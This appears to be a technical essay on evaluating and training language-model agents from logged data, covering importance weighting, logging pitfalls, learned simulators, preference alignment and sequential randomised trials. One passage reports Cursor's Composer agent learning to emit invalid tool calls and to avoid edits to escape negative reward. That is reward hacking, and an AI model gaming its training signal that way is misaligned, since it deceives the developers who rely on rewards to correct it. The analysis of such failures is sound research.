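A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small differences between two models therefore compound with each token. If the target model gives each token of a logged 100-token reply a probability 5% lower than the logging model did, the reply's importance weight is $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$. The weight of ten such replies is about $5\times10^{-23}$, even if both models treat customers in much the same way.

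The state is the whole conversation, along with the agent's instructions, any documents it retrieved and the results of its tool calls. Few tickets share the same state beyond the first message, so the analyst has to rely on statistical models instead of counts.

One remedy is to group replies by what they do. Let $c$ be the kind of reply, such as a clarifying question, and $a$ its exact text. Then

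$$\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\mu(a\mid h)}=\frac{\pi(c\mid h)}{\mu(c\mid h)}\times\frac{\pi(a\mid c,h)}{\mu(a\mid c,h)}.$$

The last ratio concerns only the wording. The analyst can drop it if wording doesn't affect what follows, or if both models would word the reply the same way. Then, if the logging model asks a question 30% of the time and the target model 60%, a logged question has a weight of 2 however it is worded. But if one model's questions are clearer, grouping them breaks consistency, just as grouping two different teams under the label "escalate" did.

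Neither model outputs its probability of asking a question, because that probability is a sum over every possible wording of one. The analyst can estimate it by giving both models the old transcript, drawing 200 replies from each and counting the questions, which can't be done with a doctor. A developer can also have the agent choose the kind of reply in a separate step, with a recorded probability, before writing the text.

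### What a model can record exactly

Rawat describes how YouTube logs every recommendation with its probability and corrects for that probability during learning. We can do the same with language models. When a model samples a reply, it uses random numbers to choose among the possible tokens. These numbers are unrelated to how the ticket would turn out, so the model's own choice is unconfounded given its input.

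Recorded probabilities also correct for information that was in the model's input but was not logged. If a model had made the escalations in the hidden-severity example, each escalated ticket would have a recorded probability of 0.8 or 0.2. Weighting by the inverse of these probabilities would give the correct 77.5% for escalating everyone, even though severity is missing from the log. An outcome model fitted to the same log would still give the wrong figure.

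The log has to record the probability the system used when it picked each token. That probability depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likelier tokens. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the model picks the first one 69% of the time. If the log still records 0.6, twenty such picks in a row make the weight wrong by a factor of about 17. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest token, so positivity fails for every other reply.

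The program that runs the agent, often called a harness, can also make the log inaccurate. It assembles the model's input, carries out tool calls and shortens long histories. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, therefore captures the tokens where the model is served, because a transcript that the harness has rewritten may not convert back into the tokens the model produced. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) lists differences between commercial coding agents and the simpler loops used in research, including permission checks and automatic retries and repairs. Its remedy is to train with the commercial agent itself and attach a record of origin to every request.

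### How confounding returns

The model's own choice isn't the only decision that affects what ends up in the log. Many companies use a router, which sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger one. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, point out that this can make the stronger model look worse, just as escalation looked harmful when staff escalated mostly severe tickets.

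Because a router is software, a developer can save every input the router used to choose a model. But if it sends every query above a fixed difficulty score to the stronger model, the saved scores will reveal a lack of positivity, because no query above that score went to the weaker model. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for routing.

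When a reviewer edits or overrides a model's draft, the recorded probability covers only the draft. Retries can also bias the log, and they are easier to overlook. Suppose a model's answers are right half the time, on first tries and retries alike, and every user who gets a wrong answer asks once more. If the log keeps only the last answer, 75% of the logged answers are right. The recorded probabilities can't correct this because they cover how likely the model was to write each answer, but not how likely that answer was to be kept.

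Filters that drop failures can do more damage, especially if the model trains on what remains. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a case in the training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The team at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward. If a task succeeds 30% of the time and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average and an invalid call earns 0. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

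The same team found a subtler version of the problem. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Composer made edits less and less often until the team changed the reward. *LEGO-RL* also filters out runs invalidated by infrastructure or execution failures, which is safe only if the agent's own actions don't cause those failures. For instance, an agent that starts very slow programs will cause more timeouts.

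Pooling logs from different model versions can also bias the estimate. Suppose an old model handled 100 tickets in January and asked a question on 20 of them, and a new model handled 100 tickets in February and asked on 80. Asking made no difference to success, but the success rate rose from 60% in January to 80% in February because the company had fixed a fault. In the pooled log, 76% of tickets with the question succeed, compared with 64% of those without it. Weighting each ticket by the inverse of its own model's recorded probability of the choice it made gives 70% for both. An analyst who has only the pooled log, without dates or versions, would estimate a 50% propensity for every ticket and still find a false 12-point benefit from asking.

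The harness can carry out a different action from the one the model wrote. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks performed through text commands. The agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." when it was already there, so the command wasn't available. The collection software replaced it with "go to cabinet 1", the first command on its list that shared two words with the agent's text. The environment then responded to the substituted command, so an analyst who pairs that response with the model's original text violates consistency.

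### Testing off-policy evaluation on agents

Liu and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether one agent's log can be used to rank other agents. They used four benchmarks: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated experiments), WebShop (shopping on a simulated website) and HotpotQA (questions that require several searches). The logs contained 256 to 744 runs per setting, and the average run length ranged from 6 to 30 steps. The agents that produced the logs succeeded in only 3.5% to 12.5% of runs.

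ADWM learns a simulator from the log. It compresses each observation into 64 numbers. The target agent reads a translated version of these numbers and chooses an action. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, then produces the next observation, and another part of the system predicts the reward. The average over 32 or 64 simulated runs estimates the agent's value. The diffusion model generates each observation as a whole, so an early wrong token can't cause errors in the rest of it, but errors can still build up from step to step.

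The target agents chose actions very differently from the logging agents. When half of a target's actions were random, the natural logarithm of a run's importance weight reached ±18 nats on ScienceWorld, ±24 on HotpotQA, ±28 on WebShop and ±35 on ALFWorld. A nat is one unit of the natural logarithm, so 35 nats is a factor of about $1.6\times10^{15}$. The weights therefore ranged over about 16 orders of magnitude on ScienceWorld and about 30 on ALFWorld.

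The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true values, which is +1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

| Method | Mean over six settings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 | +0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 | +0.40 |
| Direct reward model | −0.07 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 | +0.82 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
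| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 | +0.90 |

ADWM's lead is less impressive than it looks. Five of the six settings each compared only five policies, all made from a single agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. More random actions nearly always meant a lower score. Based on the published success rates, a rule that ignores the log and ranks the policies by how rarely they act at random would have correlations of 0.90, 0.97, 0.97, 1.00 and 0.90 in these settings. ADWM's correlation equals the rule's in two of them and is lower in the other three. The sixth setting pooled ten policies made in the same way from two agents, and ADWM's correlation was 0.81.

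The standard methods were also at a disadvantage. The logging agents ran at a temperature of zero, so they had no real action probabilities to divide by, and the team used token probabilities as a substitute. Fitted Q-evaluation assumed the target agent would take whichever action had the highest estimated value, because the agent didn't output a probability for every action. Its estimates therefore hardly depended on what the agent would actually do.

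The +0.48 for weighted importance sampling, the self-normalised form, comes from artefacts. In long runs, one trajectory had nearly all the weight. Liu and colleagues attribute the method's high correlations, 0.90 to 0.97 in three settings, to ties that appeared when the computer rounded tiny weights to zero. They found another artefact in the usual version of fitted Q-evaluation, which scored about +0.9 in every setting because its formula lowers the estimate as random actions increase, whatever the log contains. They corrected this artefact before the comparison.

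ADWM's estimated values are also inaccurate. In one ALFWorld setting, the true success rate fell from 25% to zero as random actions increased, while the estimates stayed between 77% and 79%. Training counted each successful run five times, which could explain part of the overestimate. In the same setting, rankings from single random seeds had correlations ranging from −0.50 to +1.00, and the reported +0.80 came only from averaging over five seeds.

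The theory also contains an error. ADWM steers its simulator towards observations that suit the target agent, using a formula that omits the usual division by the logging policy's probabilities. The paper's proof that this formula can still exactly recover the target's distribution is wrong because it drops the leftover logging probabilities.

In the two-decision support log, such steering at full strength would put the success rate of "ask first and never escalate" at 77%, when the correct rate is 70%. Staff seldom followed that policy after a bad turn, so the simulator would produce a bad turn after 6% of questions instead of 20%. The resulting estimate would be the same as the unweighted average of the matching tickets. ADWM uses weaker steering, and removing the steering lowered the correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30, so it may help with ranking even if it distorts the values.

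The study is good evidence that importance weights over whole text trajectories fail when the agents differ this much. It doesn't show that a learned simulator can be used to tell which of two competent agents is better. Liu and colleagues suggest using ADWM to rank candidates and then testing the best or most closely matched ones in a small number of live runs, which would also show how far off the simulator is.

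### A few human ratings and a model as judge

Single responses are easier to evaluate than conversations, because a new model can answer old prompts without sending the answers to anyone. However, people have usually rated only the old model's answers. Another model can rate the new ones, but its ratings may be biased.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, start with the judge's average rating of the new answers and correct it with the judge's errors on the old ones:

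$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \hat g(\text{new}_j)+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\big[g_i-\hat g(\text{old}_i)\big].$$

Here $\hat g$ is the judge's rating, $g_i$ is the human rating, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the judge overrates long answers by 0.20 and rates short ones correctly. Long answers make up 20% of the old model's output and 80% of the new model's. If the judge's average for the new answers is 0.80, the true value is $0.80-0.8\times0.20=0.64$. Prediction-powered inference, an existing method, uses equal weights and subtracts only $0.2\times0.20=0.04$. The doubly robust estimator would correctly give each long answer four times the weight it has in that method, but it needs probability ratios that are unstable for long texts and often unavailable.

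OTROPE instead converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then weights the old answers to resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It uses optimal transport, which finds how to move weight from one set of points to another over the smallest total distance. The basic form gives each new answer's weight to the nearest rated old answer, while the version used in practice spreads it over several close ones.

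The estimate is consistent if either the judge's ratings converge to the human ones, or the old answers cover the same range of meanings as the new ones and the judge makes similar errors on similar answers. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow when meanings vary along many underlying dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the part of the error bound that depends on human ratings takes about $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many ratings.

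The team tested the method on two public datasets of human preferences, using a group of small models as the judge. The table gives the average error in the target's estimated win rate.

| Target | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered inference | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
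| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |

DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger judge, had errors of 0.153 to 0.228 when used alone. OTROPE's error varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.077 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In four further tests that represented answers by simple word counts, OTROPE was best in two, tied in one and did worse than the doubly robust estimator in the other. Xiang and colleagues leave for future work conversations in which each reply affects what the customer writes next. A human rating of an answer is also a different outcome from whether a ticket was solved.

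### Doubly robust preference alignment

Double robustness can also help when a developer trains a model on preferences. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the reference policy, which wrote the logged answers. The outcome model is a model of people's preferences, and the propensities are the reference policy's probabilities. The estimate is consistent if either is right.

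Suppose the reference policy writes short answers 80% of the time, people prefer a long answer to a short one 70% of the time, and the new policy always writes long answers. The new policy's true win rate is $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.5=0.66$. A preference model that predicts 0.5 for every pair estimates it as 0.50. In the 32% of logged pairs that contain one long and one short answer, the long answer wins 20 percentage points more often than predicted, and it has a weight of $1/0.2=5$. Each pair supplies two comparisons, so the correction is $\tfrac12\times0.32\times5\times0.2=0.16$, which raises the estimate to the true 0.66.

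Common training methods each rely on one particular component being right. Methods based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) depend on a separately trained reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends on the reference policy. Xu and colleagues first checked their estimator on generated film reviews, where the true win rate was 0.681. With enough data, the error became small if either of the estimator's two components was right, but it barely fell beyond 800 examples if both were wrong.

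They then trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reference policy known to be wrong. With GPT-4o as the judge, their method beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On a dialogue task, one version beat PPO 57% of the time and was about equal to DPO. On a broader set of instructions, the method did about as well as the DPO variants designed for noisy preferences.

The guarantee holds only if the reference policy could plausibly have generated the new policy's answers. The team capped large weights, which weakens the correction where the two policies differ most. The method also does not correct for hidden confounders in the preferences, such as unrecorded differences in users' expertise.

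### Training on recorded work

Several developers now train agents on logs of real use. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code programmers ended up writing. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves on, the system treats the code now between those two parts as the right answer. Another model shortens this text, and filters remove unsafe or doubtful examples. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months.

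This is a form of imitation, so the earlier warnings apply. The timing is sound because the context comes from the moment of the request. Exchangeability is doubtful because a programmer may rely on a conversation or a file that the model can't see. Consistency is also uncertain because people saw the model's suggestion before settling on their code, so an error they miss can become a training target. Dong and colleagues note that the final code may also be a temporary workaround. The five-month figure compares different months, so changes in users or projects could account for part of the increase.

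Another weakness of acceptance rates is that the model influences how many suggestions there are to accept. Cursor reports that a new version of its completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since $0.79\times1.28=1.01$. That may still be an improvement, because programmers had fewer bad suggestions to reject. At Tencent, the share of code written by the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the gain there did not come only from making fewer suggestions.

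Cursor mostly avoids the off-policy problem when training Composer by collecting new data. It can release a new version every five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the model being trained and the importance weights stay close to 1. The choices in the log are largely the model's own, which helps with exchangeability, but the broken tool calls show that missing outcomes can still distort the training. In a live A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but the test is stronger evidence than Tencent's monthly figures.

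*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses recorded sessions with coding agents to build simulated users. A language model learns how particular people tend to respond, then simulates their responses in new conversations. This lets the agent try actions that nobody took in the log, with the usual risk that simulated users don't react like real ones. Kimi-K2.6 both simulates the users and evaluates the conversations, so its evaluation may share the simulation's mistakes.

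### What a useful log must store

Most of these problems are much cheaper to prevent than to correct. A developer who may later want to evaluate or train another agent should store the following for every decision:

| Item | What to record | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The exact tokens the model received, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and shortened histories | Hidden confounders, and a target model that can't be given the same input |
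| Options available | The tools, commands and routes open at that moment, and any that a rule excluded | Mistaking a forbidden action for a rare one |
| Action and probability | The tokens produced, their probabilities under the sampling settings used, the action that ran, and the router's choice with its probability | Wrong importance weights, and results paired with the wrong action |
| Version | The model, prompt, harness and tools, with the date, and a copy of the model that still runs | Bias from pooled versions, and probabilities that nobody can recompute |
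| Human interventions | Every draft, edit, retry and override, who made it and a short reason | Treating a person's decision as the model's |
| Outcome | The result of every case, including crashes and abandoned tasks, measured in the same way whatever the agent did | Actions that look good because their failures are missing |

Liu and colleagues could explain the mistaken trip to the cabinet because their log listed all 29 commands available at that step. Their WebShop log was less complete. An agent bought a shirt that wasn't offered in the requested colour or size and still scored 0.727, but the log didn't break down the score, so the team couldn't tell which requirements had earned the points. In another run, the agent wrote that a product didn't match the request, bought it anyway and received full marks. What an agent writes therefore can't replace a separate measurement of the outcome.

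Full contexts contain personal data and business secrets, so a company may have to delete parts of them. It should keep the action probabilities calculated before the deletion, so that importance weights still work for any policy that doesn't need the deleted parts.

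## Deciding when to randomise, and designing the trial

Even with a complete log, any answer depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check from the log. Randomising the decisions makes exchangeability true by design, but it takes time and exposes people to actions that may be worse. Whether a trial is worthwhile depends partly on how often analyses of records have agreed with trials of the same question.

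### How often records and trials agree

Hormone therapy is the best-known mismatch between observational studies and randomised trials. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies, which estimated that women on combined hormone therapy had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of other women. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial with over 16,000 women, reported a ratio of 1.29. Starting follow-up too late, as described earlier, explains part of the gap. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* also found that women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease than women in the observational studies, and that the effects depended on when women started therapy.

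The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested more systematically whether observational analyses agree with randomised trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) covers 32 drug trials that the project emulated with American insurance claims. The team registered each protocol before comparing any outcomes.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closer emulations | 16 looser emulations |
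|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

These figures are close to a best case, because the team chose trials that the claims data seemed able to emulate and defined a "closer" emulation only afterwards.

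Adjustment usually brought the database estimate closer to the trial result, sometimes much closer. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87. The unadjusted claims data gave 0.57, and matching patients on their recorded characteristics raised the estimate to 0.82. But in PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80, adjustment moved the database estimate further away, from 0.95 to 1.02.

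*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examines what predicted disagreement between the database study and the trial in 29 of these pairs. Three features accounted for nearly all the variation beyond chance. Some treatments began in hospital, where claims data don't record them. Some trials required patients to stop an existing medicine when they joined, which doctors rarely do in ordinary care. And some drugs worked slowly, while patients outside trials often stopped taking them early. In each case the database study estimated a somewhat different effect from the trial. The result is exploratory because the team selected these features by trying all 1,024 combinations of ten candidates on only 29 pairs.

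A broader review found weaker agreement. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. The results were almost the same on average, but an average doesn't show how far a single emulation may be from its trial. An earlier analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, also found similar results on average, yet in 17.6% of its comparisons the observational and trial results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

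In nearly all these pairs, the analysts could have known the trial's result before they began. Predicting a trial that is still running is a harder test. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, presented predictions for seven such trials. Six had since reported results, and four of those results were statistically compatible with the predictions. One of the four, PRONOUNCE, stopped early with an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any reasonable prediction would have been compatible with it.

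This evidence applies only loosely to AI agents. Of the 106 pairs, 99 concerned drugs, and Wang and colleagues excluded behavioural and educational interventions, which are the most like a conversation with a support agent. Most of the comparisons also involved a single treatment choice rather than a policy with several decisions. The earlier dialysis example is closer, because doctors decide again at each visit whether to start. The emulation with a correctly aligned clock matched the trial in that case, but one match is weak evidence about policies in general.

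A company that has run one experiment can use it to check estimates from its logs. Wang and Schneeweiss recommend first reproducing a completed trial from the records, then applying the same data and methods to a nearby question, and finally testing how the new answer changes if it is off by the same amount as the first. Suppose an experiment showed that escalating after three failed answers instead of four raised the share of tickets solved by 2 percentage points, while the log estimate was 5 points. If the log estimate for escalating after two failed answers instead of three is 4 points, subtracting the 3-point discrepancy leaves 1 point. This assumes that both log estimates have the same bias, which the company can't test without running an experiment on the second change.

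### When a log will not do

A trial is worth considering if a plausible hidden confounder would reverse the conclusion. In the log with unrecorded severity, a hidden factor that changed the odds of escalation by a factor of 1.65 was enough to account for the apparent harm. Asking staff how they decide may show whether such a factor is likely, but a conclusion from a randomised trial doesn't depend on that judgement.

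The log is also inadequate if it contains few or no examples of the actions the new policy would take, or if the estimated gain is smaller than its uncertainty. If the estimated gain is 2 points with an interval from −3 to 7, a developer has little reason to change the policy. More logged tickets would narrow that interval, but they wouldn't remove a bias of 2 points.

Finally, the new policy may change how people behave. Customers who learn that a machine answers first may ask for a human at once, and staff who expect an agent to catch mistakes may check less carefully. Past records can't show either reaction if nothing similar has happened.

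A trial is unnecessary if the log already contains a good experiment, as it did for the clarifying question, which staff asked at random. It is also unnecessary if no plausible result would change the decision. In the two-decision log, always asking the question raised the success rate to 73.2%, and better escalation added 0.8 points. A two-arm trial would need about 95,000 tickets to have an 80% chance of detecting those 0.8 points. If the better escalation rule costs nothing and is easy to reverse, a developer can adopt it without a trial and watch for problems.

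Some trials aren't feasible because there are too few cases or the outcome takes years. *An Overview of Adaptive Designs* warns that designs which randomise again according to earlier results are poorly suited to such slow outcomes. Recruitment can also fail. Low enrolment contributed to the early end of PRONOUNCE and delayed two other trials in the prediction exercise by years.

Randomising is unethical if there is already good evidence that one option is worse, or if it could cause serious harm that the participants haven't accepted and nobody can undo. A company shouldn't randomise whether to escalate suspected fraud, for example, but it can still randomise the other tickets, or randomise between two acceptable ways of escalating the fraud cases. If no acceptable trial is possible and the logged data aren't enough to answer the question, the analyst should report a wide interval, and keeping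 the current policy is often sensible.

### A trial that randomises twice

An ordinary trial randomises each participant once, whereas a SMART can randomise them again at later decision points, with options that depend on what has happened so far. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* credits the design to Susan Murphy, who built on work by Lavori and Dawson. Her 2005 paper is the usual reference for it.

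Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues (2016), in *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD*, used a SMART to study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder over a school year. They recruited 152 children aged 5 to 12, and 146 completed the study.

1. The first randomisation gave each child either a low dose of a stimulant or a low-intensity behavioural treatment. The behavioural treatment included eight group training sessions for parents and a daily report card from school, which parents rewarded at home.
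2. After eight weeks, and then every month, parents and teachers rated whether the child needed more help. Two clinicians who didn't know the child's first treatment had to agree.
3. Children who needed more help were randomised again, either to a stronger version of the same treatment or to the addition of the other one. The rest continued as before, but could be randomised later if they got worse.

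The trial therefore contained four regimes, each with a starting treatment and a rule for what to do if that treatment wasn't enough. A child who did well on behavioural treatment alone fits two of them, because "behavioural, then add medication" and "behavioural, then intensify" both leave that child's treatment unchanged.

The analysis has to correct for the second randomisation, which leaves children who needed more help underrepresented in each regime. Of the 72 children in the analysis who started with behavioural treatment, about 48 needed more help at school. Suppose 24 of them had medication added and the other 24 had the behavioural treatment intensified. The regime that adds medication when needed then fits 48 children: the 24 who had medication added and the 24 who needed nothing more. Those who needed nothing more make up half of this group, but only a third of all 72 starters.

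Weighting each child by the inverse of their probability of following the regime corrects this. A child who was randomised once had a probability of 0.5 and gets a weight of 2, while a child who was randomised twice had a probability of $0.5\times0.5$ and gets a weight of 4. The weighted counts are then 48 and 96, which restores the correct one-third. These are the importance weights used in off-policy evaluation, except that the researchers set the probabilities themselves. *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes*, a later SMART, uses the same weights and enters each responder twice, once for each regime the person fits.

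| Regime | Classroom rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events outside class per year |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, then intensify | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioural, then add medication | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication, then raise the dose | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication, then add behavioural | 14.3 | 5.5 |

Overall, children who started with behavioural treatment had 8.4 rule violations an hour at the end of the year, compared with 12.6 for those who started with medication. A later review, *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, reports that starting with behavioural treatment also cost less.

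The best complete regime is less certain. Pelham and colleagues favoured starting with behavioural treatment and adding medication, which did well on several measures. But intensifying the behavioural treatment instead led to fewer rule violations, their primary outcome. Parents' and teachers' ratings of core ADHD symptoms didn't differ significantly between any of the regimes.

### Why the best steps may not make the best sequence

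Medication had looked better early on. Of the children who started with it, 47% needed more help at school, compared with 67% of those who started with behavioural treatment. A trial that compared only the first treatments on this measure would have favoured medication, which had the worse result at the end of the year.

Low attendance at parent training may help explain the poor results of adding behavioural treatment second. When children on medication were assigned to add behavioural treatment, 60% of their parents attended none of the group training sessions, and only 11% attended enough. Among families who began with behavioural treatment, 69% attended enough. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the first group includes only families whose children still needed help.

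Separate trials can miss the best sequence even when each trial's result is correct. In an invented help desk example, asking a question first delays some solutions but gives the agent information that makes its second answer much better.

| First step | Solved within a day | If still unsolved | Solved by that step | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 50% | Answer again | 30% | 65% |
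| Answer | 50% | Escalate | 40% | 70% |
| Ask, then answer | 40% | Answer again | 70% | 82% |
| Ask, then answer | 40% | Escalate | 40% | 64% |

Suppose a team first compares the two opening steps by how many tickets they solve within a day. Answering solves 50% and the other step solves 40%, so the team adopts answering. It then runs a second trial on the tickets that remain unsolved, where escalating solves 40% and the alternative solves 30%. Combining the better option from each trial gives a policy that solves $0.5+0.5\times0.4=70\%$ of tickets. The best sequence uses the worse option from each trial and solves $0.4+0.6\times0.7=82\%$, because the alternative to escalating solves 70% of the tickets left unsolved by the other opening step. A SMART would test all four sequences.

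*A case study of SMART attributes* points out that a trial of only one decision can't detect these delayed effects and interactions. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that every treatment in a sequence can be well established while the regime as a whole is untested. *Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART) to identify optimal sequences* simulated trials of ways to help people start insulin. It found that a SMART was more likely to identify the best regime than a multi-arm randomised trial of the same size, even though people in the multi-arm trial could also switch treatment according to their early response.

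### How many cases a SMART needs

The weights lead to a simple sample-size formula for comparing two regimes that begin with different treatments. Assume that both randomisations are 50:50, that a share $r$ of participants respond to the first treatment, and that outcomes vary equally around the regime's average among responders and others. With $N$ participants in all and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of one regime's self-normalised average is approximately

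$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[r\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2^2+(1-r)\cdot\tfrac14\cdot4^2\right]=\frac{2(2-r)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The two regimes share no participants, so their variances add. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations, the trial needs

$$N=\frac{4(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2(2-r)}{d^2}.$$

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, $(1.96+0.84)^2\approx7.85$. If half of participants respond and $d=0.5$, then $N=4\times7.85\times1.5/0.25\approx189$. If everyone responds, nobody is randomised again, and the formula gives 126, the same as for an ordinary two-arm trial.

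Pelham and colleagues planned for 150 children, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two starting treatments. Detecting the same difference between two regimes would have required about 200, given response rates of 33% and 53% at school. Their comparisons of regimes are therefore less reliable than their main result.

Comparing regimes that share a first treatment can require far more participants, because the regimes differ only for people who don't respond to it. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two second treatments requires 63 non-responders in each group. Suppose a trial splits participants equally between two first treatments, half of them respond, and the trial splits the non-responders equally between two second treatments. For either first treatment, each second-treatment group then contains one-eighth of all participants,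 so the trial needs $63\times8=504$ people.

If a second option works about equally well after either starting treatment, the analyst can pool the data from both starting treatments. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs for digital interventions, gives an example with 400 people, half of whom don't respond. The first randomisation compares 200 people with 200, and the second compares 100 non-responders with 100. But pooling hides interactions between the first and second treatments, like the one in the help desk example.

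The equal-variation assumption also fails at that help desk, because every ticket solved within a day is a success. For comparing 82% with 70%, the formula gives about 600 tickets, while a calculation from the actual rates gives about 720. Software such as *SMARTAR* can calculate the sample size for trials with yes-or-no outcomes, either to compare two regimes or to test whether any of the regimes differ. Some trials aim mainly to find the best strategy rather than to test a hypothesis. *The Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide Trial*, for example, plans to enrol 480 students and identify the best of four strategies.

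### Building a policy, confirming it and timing small actions

A SMART is mainly a way to build a policy. The highest estimate among its regimes is probably partly due to luck, and the trial may not have included current practice. A developer who needs firm evidence that the chosen policy is better than current practice should then compare the two in an ordinary two-arm trial with new cases.

For the two-decision support log, the confirmatory trial would compare the target policy, with an expected success rate of 74%, with current practice at 66.4%. It would need

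$$n=\frac{7.85\,(0.74\times0.26+0.664\times0.336)}{(0.74-0.664)^2}\approx565$$

tickets in each arm. It couldn't show which part of the policy produced the gain, but it would measure the whole policy as customers experience it, including any change in their behaviour.

Micro-randomised trials are for small actions that can be repeated many times, such as phone notifications. HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, could randomise five times a day for six weeks whether to send a suggestion, which makes 210 randomisations per person. The outcome is usually measured soon afterwards, such as the number of steps taken in the next half hour. The trial compares each person's behaviour at different times, so it may need relatively few people. It is good at showing when a suggestion helps in the short term, but a suggestion that works today may also make people ignore suggestions the following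 week.

The advantage shrinks when there are few decisions. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources*, a 2026 protocol, randomises at most twice per website visit, so its power depends mainly on the number of visitors. Most support conversations would have the same limitation.

### Changing the odds during the trial

Response-adaptive randomisation assigns more cases to the action that seems to be doing better. Suppose one action solves 60% of tickets and another 50%. If 900 of 1,000 tickets get the better action instead of 500, the actions solve 40 more tickets. But the estimated difference between the actions becomes less precise, with a variance $(1/900+1/100)/(1/500+1/500)\approx2.8$ times as large if outcomes are equally variable under both.

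Simple averages also become biased. Suppose an action solves a ticket half the time, and we try it on a second ticket only if it solved the first. Half the time it fails on the first ticket, and the observed success rate is 0%. Otherwise the observed rate is equally likely to be 100% or 50%. The average observed rate is therefore $0.5\times0+0.25\times1+0.25\times0.5=37.5\%$, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because an action that fails on the first ticket isn't tried again, so later successes can't offset the failure.

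Keeping a minimum probability for every action solves this if the analysis uses the recorded probabilities. If the action still had a 10% chance of getting a second ticket after a failure, the analyst could count each such ticket ten times and get an unbiased, though noisier, estimate. The analyst also has to allow for changes over time, for the same reason as when pooling logs from different model versions.

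Adaptive randomisation can also be used to get precise estimates instead of immediate success, by assigning more cases to the actions whose outcomes vary most. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (Li and Simchi-Levi, 2026) develops designs that do this. These designs update the assignment probabilities only a few times, between batches, and keep every probability above a minimum. Having few updates makes the experiment easier to monitor and leaves time for delayed outcomes to arrive.

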